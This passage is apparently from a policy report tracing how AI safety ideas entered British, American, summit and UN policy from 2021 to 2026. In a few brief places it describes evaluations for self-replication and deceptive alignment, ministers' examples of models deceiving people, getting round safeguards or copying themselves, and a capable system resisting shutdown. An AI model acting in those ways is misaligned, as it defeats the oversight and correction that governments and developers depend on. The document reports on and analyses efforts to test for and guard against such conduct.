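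Congress changed some of this before passing it. The U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment. The act's definition of threats includes accidents and attacks involving "emerging technologies" but does not name AI. In its report, the Senate committee named AI as a technology that people might abuse to cause a catastrophe, but it did not discuss misaligned systems.

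The act was mostly about assessing risks and preparing for disasters, and did not create a programme of AI safety research. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Senate bill to cause no direct spending (spending that happens without an annual vote) and did not estimate what agencies might need from their ordinary budgets.

### How much of this was uptake

Uptake in this period was small. The American act matched Ord's general recommendation of better horizon-scanning and partly matched his request for senior officials to take responsibility for existential risks. Unlike the British strategy and the UN report, it had legal force. The British strategy matched his request to explore options for governing advanced AI, but only because that request was easy to meet. The book's two recommendations for technical research got the weakest response. None of the official texts from these two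 years set aside an identifiable sum for alignment.

All of these actions came after the book, but some of the ideas were older. Guterres credited the idea of a special envoy to his predecessor's 2013 proposal. The AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the British government, had called for a national AI strategy in January 2021, five months before *Future Proof*. *Future Proof* noted that the United States was already studying a public computing fund, and that an American commission had recommended that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The British government later built a national computing resource, but given the earlier American work, the idea cannot be credited to *Future Proof* alone.

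The best evidence of influence is the UN report's wording. Ord and colleagues wrote in *Future Proof* in June 2021, "We do not know which extreme risk event will come next". Guterres's report uses exactly the same words, and both texts go on to suggest another pandemic or "something completely different". This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who drafted the UN text had probably read *Future Proof*, or both texts drew on the same earlier material. *Future Proof* also lists the United Nations among the bodies that Ord had advised. Longtermist advocates therefore probably had some effect on how the UN described extreme risks, but the shared wording is weaker evidence that they caused its specific proposals.

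The evidence is more circumstantial for the British strategy. Its promises overlap with *Future Proof*, which was openly intended to influence it, but officials interested in AI risk could have arrived at monitoring, expertise and computing by themselves. To show that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field, the government linked to a 2016 MIT Technology Review article in which researchers defended their worry about existential risk. The argument had therefore reached officials through at least one source older than Ord's book. Anderljung, who contributed to *Future Proof*, also co-wrote the history by Ritchie and colleagues, which does not credit the report in its account of the strategy.

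The US Senate committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, and the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government on long-term trends. It did not cite Ord. Covid-19 had also given legislators an obvious reason, independent of longtermism, to prepare for rare disasters.

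## 2023: how a £100 million British taskforce turned to safety

Britain's first large commitment to AI safety began as part of a plan for economic growth. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, whose main job was to build national expertise in AI and help businesses and public services adopt it. Seven weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, described the same money as funding for safety. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November.

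Several events that might explain the change happened within a few months, so their order matters.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government first mentions the Taskforce |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | An open letter asks AI companies to pause |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 April | Ministers announce £100 million for the Taskforce |
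| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | AI researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak describes the £100 million as safety funding |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair |
| 7 September | The government renames the Taskforce |
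| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November | The Taskforce becomes the Institute |

### A plan for growth

Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in an update to their defence and foreign policy, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The government had decided to create it before the public saw GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI released the day after the update.

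The Future of Life Institute, which had funded early AI safety projects in 2015, published the open letter. It asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments for new regulators, certification and rules on liability. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

In the white paper, ministers accepted that foundation models needed careful attention, but still called it "premature" to regulate them. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the plan as "toothless exhortation". He had chaired the Lords committee that thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate in 2018.

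The UK government announced the £100 million on 24 April in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers promised "sovereign" capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable models. The Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and procurement for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They modelled the Taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and it would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

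The plan treated safety mostly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would use AI. Donelan went further and said that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability. But reliability can mean just that a product works, which is what a hospital needs from a diagnostic tool. Ministers did not mention that a model might help someone make a weapon or might escape human control.

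### The warnings in May

Hinton, whose research had helped start the deep-learning boom, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he had some regrets about his life's work. That month, Bengio called on governments to respond to existential risk.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed how severe the existential risk from AI was, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Six days later all three, along with Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

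GPT-4 and the open letter came before the April announcement, so neither was enough by itself to make safety the Taskforce's main purpose. The resignation, the meeting and the statement all came in the seven weeks between that announcement and Sunak's new description of the money. The timing is consistent with their having changed his mind, but it is not enough to establish who persuaded ministers. Sunak did mention the warnings, telling an audience in June that "the very pioneers of AI" were worried about threats up to "the most extreme risks of all".

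### A new purpose in June

In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given at an industry conference, Sunak (2023) said that with its £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The sum had not changed since April. He put the Taskforce under safety research, the first of three parts of his strategy, and moved public services to the third, where he linked them to other investments.

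The change is also clear in the UK government's press release of 18 June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

| | 24 April | 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | "Sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" | "Vital AI safety research" |
| Planned work | Infrastructure and public-service procurement | Research on risks, and advice on international "guardrails" |
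| First deadline | Public-service pilots within six months | The AI safety summit later in the year |
| Why safety matters | People and businesses will adopt AI if they trust it | The risks themselves, and also trust |
| Who takes part | Government and industry | Government, industry and academia |

Ministers still wrote about seizing "extraordinary opportunities", and Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, said the Taskforce would help AI deliver growth.

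The choice of chair was probably a better sign of the Taskforce's direction. Hogarth had signed the March letter and written an essay warning companies against racing to build artificial general intelligence, in which he said, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". He had also co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and had founded the concert website Songkick and a venture capital fund. He took the job unpaid, alongside his existing work, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make those models safe.

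The Taskforce kept both its old and new purposes for several more months. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, still listed British AI capability and public-sector uses among the Taskforce's jobs. Nine days later Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the House of Lords that its core mission was to support the use of foundation models and to evaluate their risks. Ministers had spoken of "sovereign" capability in April, but Camrose said the Taskforce was not competing with companies to build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4.

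Camrose later acknowledged, in evidence to the UK Parliament, that the emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper. He thought the paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but insisted that its content had not.

### Hiring researchers

When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September, the day it took that name. It measured its growth by its researchers' combined experience in frontier AI, which had risen from three years to 50 in eleven weeks.

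The hires included Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning professor who became research director, and David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge who helped plan the research. Others came from DeepMind, Microsoft and American AI safety non-profits. Hogarth also recruited an advisory board of AI scientists and security officials. Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sat on it with Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser.

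Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that the team's fifty years of experience came from ten people (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also said companies were offering some candidates ten times as much to stay in the private sector.

Baroness Harding noted that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good safeguards without people from other disciplines. Hogarth replied that the Taskforce would deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons first, because acting late on them could do great harm, while it built up its other work. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, supported the Taskforce but asked why this kind of security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which released open models, welcomed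 the safety work but wanted more investment in smaller companies and developers that were not at the frontier.

By 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report, its researchers' combined experience had reached 150 years. Jade Leung, who had contributed to *Future Proof*, had joined from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, had come from the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The following February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that Krueger was returning to academia and that Chowdhury was also leaving but would collaborate in other ways. By then there were 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience. Hogarth had shown that he could attract specialists to government, which some had thought impossible, but their years of experience don't measure what they achieved.

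### The first evaluations

The researchers' main task was evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do or tends to do. For instance, an evaluator might ask a model for help with the steps of a cyberattack and judge whether its answers would make the attack easier for someone with little skill. The Taskforce did not have time to develop all these tests itself before the summit, so it worked with outside organisations, eleven of them by the end of October.

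ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. Apollo Research looked for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. The Collective Intelligence Project sent its two founders to help develop tests of AI's social effects. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, helped the taskforce connect with other scientists.

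The team presented its first results at Bletchley Park in ten-minute demonstrations covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one, researchers varied the clues they gave a model about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described this demonstration to MPs a few days later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). At the same hearing, Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, said that much of the Taskforce's work had not yet been peer reviewed and called the build "very much work in progress". The demonstrations helped delegates discuss the risks but did not fully assess any model's safety.

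### Early access to models

A government needs a company's permission to test its model before public release. In June, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share.

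By September the Taskforce was calling this "deep model access", but at the end of October it was still working with the companies to secure that access. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that officials were still negotiating the agreements, which he called very complex because they covered trade secrets, intellectual property and security. The agreements provided for access without logging, so that companies would not use the government's test questions in future versions of their models. This mattered because a question about a weapon could reveal what security officials knew.

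Officials had not asked for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Clifford's principle was that governments should test a model in the form the public would get. If a company offered only a chatbot, officials could test the model through the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, officials should be able to test it that way too. If the company planned to release the weights, officials needed the full model.

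This is a sensible way to check for misuse by customers. It is less useful for alignment, because researchers who can only send questions to a model cannot study what happens inside it. That kind of study, called interpretability research, was one of the four areas that Ord and colleagues had wanted the government to fund. The Taskforce planned some large interpretability experiments, but to run them on companies' closed models it would have needed deeper access than officials were then requesting.

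On 2 November, nine companies agreed with a group of governments that officials could test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI joined the three companies that had made the June promise. Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments: companies lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed for some tests, and competition would push them to cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted that it could take as long again.

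Nothing obliged the companies to keep either promise. Clifford said they could in theory "renege and walk away" the next day. But Hogarth reported on 5 February 2024 that testing before release had begun on models from leading companies, so at least some of them had cooperated within eight months of the first promise. The public learned little from this testing at first, because the results announced in AISI's *Fourth progress report* in May 2024 came from tests on models that were already publicly available.

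### From taskforce to institute

The UK government set out the final change of 2023 in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament. It gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced AI, carrying out basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments, companies and researchers. The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, had been the main purposes of the April plan, but they stayed with the technology department. Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board and research team moved to AISI.

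UK ministers said in the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would examine risks ranging from biased answers to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility of humans losing control of AI completely. Its first task was to prepare tests for the powerful models that officials expected companies to release in 2024.

Ministers hoped that AISI's tests would work as an early warning system, a purpose similar to that of the tripwires in *The Precipice*. Unlike a tripwire, which could stop a system, AISI could only report its findings to the company and the government. It would not be a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

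Mian gave MPs three reasons for publicly funding this work, none of which depends on concern for distant generations. Companies were under commercial pressure to release their models quickly, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of evaluation was so new that there was a strong case for the state to fund it. The third reason is close to Ord's argument about public goods, because better tests would help every country and company that used them.

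### How far the money went

Mian said the £100 million covered the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, an average of £50 million a year, but he did not say how the government had divided it between the two years. Ministers also promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money.

The Taskforce's average annual budget was about a third more than the £37.3 million a year that *Future Proof* had proposed for AI in 2021. But £35 million of that proposal was for computing, and the Taskforce's main computing was funded separately. Its average budget was more than twenty times the remaining £2.3 million a year. The computing came through the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers for researchers to which AISI would have priority access. Neither the network nor the fund that Ord and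 colleagues had proposed was only for safety research.

The budget was small compared with what companies were spending. Hogarth told the Lords committee that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. The taskforce's £100 million was well under one per cent of that $20 billion.

Neither progress report gives the amount the Taskforce actually spent, on safety research or anything else, though according to the first, its costs would go into the technology department's annual accounts. In September Hogarth told peers that the money had so far gone mainly on bringing researchers into government. Ten people at £100,000 each, the annual salary *Future Proof* had assumed for technical experts, would cost £1 million a year. Even at £200,000 each, the 23 researchers in place by early 2024 would cost £4.6 million a year, less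 than a tenth of the average annual budget. Total spending was certainly higher, because these sums exclude civil servants, outside partners and computing. But since the team was this small for most of the year, spending on safety research in 2023 was probably well below £50 million.

Most of the work was on evaluation, and little was on the alignment research that Ord had called for in 2020. AISI's plans for basic research included "novel approaches to safer AI systems", but the examples ranged from studying unexpected new abilities to reducing the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create. In February 2024 Hogarth was still promising to say more about this research "in the coming months".

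## The Bletchley summit and international AI governance, 2023 to 2026

The companies made their testing promises on 2 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that Britain held at Bletchley Park. Governments have since held three more summits in the series, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel and forum on AI.

*The Precipice* called for international collaboration on AI safety and for governments to explore new institutions. The call for collaboration was so broad that the Bletchley summit was enough to meet it. The call for institutions can serve as a stricter test. Ord wanted institutions through which countries could commit together, which would require binding promises and a way to check whether members keep them.

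| Date | Step | Who hosts or pays | New institution for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Britain | No |
| From November 2023 | International AI Safety Report | Britain | A standing group of experts |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea and Britain | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | France, with India | No |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | India | No |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue, and the first report of the UN scientific panel | UN bodies | Yes, but only to advise and discuss |
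| September 2026 | Andy Burnham's proposal for global standards | Not settled | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | France, as host | No |
| November 2026 | António Guterres's call for a global framework | Not settled | Proposed |

None of these steps legally binds a government or a company. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding treaty on AI in this period, but the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the loss of control that worried Ord.

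### What governments agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The confirmed organisations listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) include the leading American AI companies, China's Alibaba and Tencent, the UN and the OECD. The list also includes CLTR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy, as well as groups that work mainly on the harms of existing AI, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Unions and campaign groups complained that the summit gave too much weight to technology companies and distant dangers.

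On the first day 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that people did not fully understand what these models could do. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is Ord's main worry about AI.

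The Declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk, although the heads of three of the companies had signed a statement about extinction that May. A government could agree to the word "catastrophic" while thinking only of a very damaging cyberattack. The signatories also set no limit on what companies can build. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and leave each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

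The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration created no organisation and committed no money. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but did not decide who would belong to it or who would fund it. Most of the cooperation was to take place through "existing international fora". Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme at the summit, but it was for responsible AI in Africa, which is closer to development aid than to safety research.

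The Declaration is probably most significant because both the United States and China signed it. Ord had expected any country that tried to slow technology on its own to fail, so an agreement that left out either of the two leading AI powers would have been of little use. Signing showed that both governments were willing to acknowledge the danger publicly, but not that either would make sacrifices to reduce it.

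China was also missing from the more practical agreement the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that joined the companies in supporting tests of new models: Britain, the United States, the European Union and eight other countries, all American allies or partners. China may have been left out because some of these tests draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which would be hard to share with a rival. As a result, China and the United States agreed on a description of the problem without agreeing on how to work on it.

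Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. They suggested turning the companies' voluntary promises into law and testing models early in training. They also discussed presuming certain models dangerous until proven safe, so that these models would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another suggestion was an infallible off-switch for AI that runs critical infrastructure. This would be difficult with a highly capable system, which might resist being shut down, as in Ord's example, so engineers would first have to solve part of the alignment problem. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

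### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's most lasting product was a scientific report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The governments at Bletchley supported this "State of the Science" review, and the British technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the group that would write it. Countries at the summit could send representatives to an advisory panel, but the writers were to be independent.

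Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, with contributions from 96 experts. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026, just before the Delhi summit, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The reports summarise evidence and don't recommend policies.

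The governments that welcomed the report at Bletchley and Seoul gave no figure for its cost in either declaration. Britain commissioned it and AISI has provided its secretariat, so British taxpayers have paid at least the central cost of a document that any government can read for free. Ord expected countries to leave this sort of public good to one another. Britain was willing to pay for this one, probably because a report is cheap and it brought the country some prestige.

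The report also partly fills a gap in Ord's list, which had no item for criticism of the argument that AI is an existential risk. Bengio was not a neutral chair, since he had called on governments to respond to existential risk. But his co-authors included people who disagreed with him, and in the 2025 edition they wrote that experts differed widely on how likely humans were to lose control of AI. The report gives governments a common body of evidence but does not oblige them to act on it.

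### Promises by companies at Seoul

South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its strongest commitments came from companies. The UK Government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and xAI. Zhipu.ai, from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates also signed. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025.

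Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

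A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a valuable product, so it was a bigger commitment than any company had made at Bletchley. However, each company would set its own thresholds and decide whether its models had crossed them. It could also change its approach later, as long as it explained why. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

The early results were mixed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic published frameworks with thresholds. But companies had been slow to keep their earlier promise to let AISI test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April that three of four major developers had yet to provide this access. Hogarth had written in February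 that such testing had begun. Both accounts can be right if testing had begun with only one of the four.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces two texts that governments signed. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had backed testing at Bletchley, agreed to a short declaration. They also announced that they wanted their safety institutes to work together, which led to an international network of them. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then agreed to a longer statement.

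The ministers were more specific about loss of control than the countries at Bletchley had been. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. Their other main example was a model that helped someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that governments had a role in preventing the "misalignment" of highly capable AI agents.

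The governments planned to work with companies and scientists on shared thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest the summits came to a common limit set by governments rather than companies. The OECD later surveyed experts on the subject, but the survey did not establish an agreed limit.

China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministerial statement, so a Chinese company promised more at the summit than the Chinese government did. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024), Britain welcomed China's part in the discussions but did not explain why China had not signed.

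### From safety to action, adoption and impact

The names of the summits show how their subject changed.

| Summit | Official name | Words from the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "the need for the safe development of AI" |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "safety, innovation, and inclusivity are interrelated goals" |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | "inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet" |
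| Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "maximizing societal and economic benefits" |

The change was gradual. At Bletchley the countries had already written about AI's "enormous global opportunities". Seoul then made innovation and inclusivity official goals equal to safety, and ministers there promised to "support the adoption of AI in key industrial sectors" such as manufacturing and finance. At Delhi the countries still wanted AI to be secure. Many poorer countries had good reason to welcome the change, because they had little prospect of building frontier models and were more worried about missing the benefits.

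Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement and that France secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments. That is roughly 900 times the £100 million Britain had given the Taskforce. The two sums had different purposes, but the comparison gives some idea of how the hosts' priorities had changed.

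China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The American delegation also reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and inclusivity. The British government thought the statement said too little about global governance and national security.

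Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated that explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). If the government's explanation was sincere, Britain refused to sign because the summits it had started had moved too far from safety. It may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, and we can't tell from the letter alone which reason mattered more.

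Participants at Bletchley had hoped to discuss legal duties and proof of safety again in Paris. The British and American refusals showed how far the group was from agreeing on these issues. Stronger wording on governance might have satisfied Britain, but it would have strengthened the American objection.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 avoided this problem with a less demanding declaration. The United States, China and Britain were among the 86 countries that endorsed it, along with two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's themes, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems.

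The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), though it highlighted voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Its signatories called secure AI "foundational to building trust" and to gaining the technology's benefits. Britain's April 2023 plan for the Taskforce had treated safety in much the same way. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

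The summit declarations had 29 signatories at Bletchley, 61 in Paris and 88 in Delhi, but their content on catastrophic risk shrank. The number of signatories is a poor measure of cooperation on safety, because it is easier to get signatures for a declaration that requires nothing of its signatories.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations moved more slowly than the summit hosts, but it has built more permanent institutions. In 2023, an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for global governance of AI. In 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which gave him a mandate for a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments.

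The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity rather than for a government or company. In June 2026 they warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", either "on its own" or through misuse by malicious people, as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). They described the possibility of AI causing harm without anyone misusing it more plainly than Guterres had in 2021.

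The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres drew on the report to warn that AI was spreading faster than institutions could adapt, that a few companies and countries controlled the most advanced systems, and that people could no longer easily tell true evidence from false. He wanted common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems. He also wanted governments to protect children, human rights and the environment, so preventing catastrophe was only one of his many aims.

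Every UN member could take part in the Dialogue. Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries present had never joined any discussion on AI, which shows how narrow the Bletchley group had been. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, coordinate the secretariat with the UN's digital technology office. Governments will meet again in New York in 2027.

The panel and the Dialogue are the clearest example of new international institutions since the book came out. They have staff, a mandate from member states and a schedule, and they fit what Ord called "incremental" institutions. But GDN Online reported that the Dialogue was never intended to produce a treaty. The panel can publish warnings, but it has no power to inspect companies or tell governments what to do. Countries can't yet use either body to make the joint commitments Ord had in mind.

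The UN panel also overlaps with Bengio's report, which began two years earlier and concentrates on the safety of general-purpose AI. The panel has a broader subject and a mandate from far more countries, so a government that distrusts Britain or the other countries behind the Bletchley process would have less reason to dismiss its findings.

### Calls for common rules in the autumn of 2026

AI safety became a central topic of international discussion again within months of the Delhi summit. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. On 21 September, Norway and Finland called for international control of frontier AI models. More than 20 countries joined them at the start, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

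The next day, Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. He said people should listen to the AI industry's own warnings about a threat to humanity, and that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek agreement.

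This plan was more ambitious than anything Britain had proposed at Bletchley, where it was content to let countries follow different approaches. But President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". The G20 normally works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Trump could block the plan. The G20 also has no permanent secretariat, so another body would have to maintain any standards.

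Burnham had more success with a narrower project. In the same speech, he announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States, which Newsroom America's *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026) describes as a way to protect critical national infrastructure. The American government was evidently willing to work with an ally on security even while it opposed global rules. Such cooperation may make both countries safer from AI-assisted attacks, but it does little to restrain companies competing to build more capable models.

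President Emmanuel Macron of France instead brought together whichever governments and companies were willing. A summit he hosted produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

In a video message three days later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That left out about nine in ten of the UN's 193 members. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could sell in signatories' markets. Governments would need to write this requirement into national law, but they could then put pressure on a company that had not signed, wherever it was based. No other proposal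 from these meetings had such a practical means of enforcement. The effect would depend on how much the principles required of companies.

The UN and Barbados jointly hosted the last meeting of the year, a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. By then 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. The hosts did not plan to negotiate a text. Global Issues reported that about 150 people were due to attend in person or online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

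At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. According to allAfrica, it would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help to put it into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked member states to develop it within a year, but his formal appeal asked them only to "begin discussions".

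Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own systems for AI safety. If the framework stays as Gill described it, a government could ignore it without breaking any law. A shared testing method could still be valuable, because many governments cannot check the models that foreign companies sell to their banks or hospitals. The oversight body might come closest to what Ord wanted, but its value would depend on whether it could get access to companies' models. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability must "reach the companies that build these systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

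Small countries had a more immediate demand. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. The switch would stop people in Barbados from using a model but would leave it running elsewhere, so it would protect more against a faulty or hijacked service than against a system its developer could not control.

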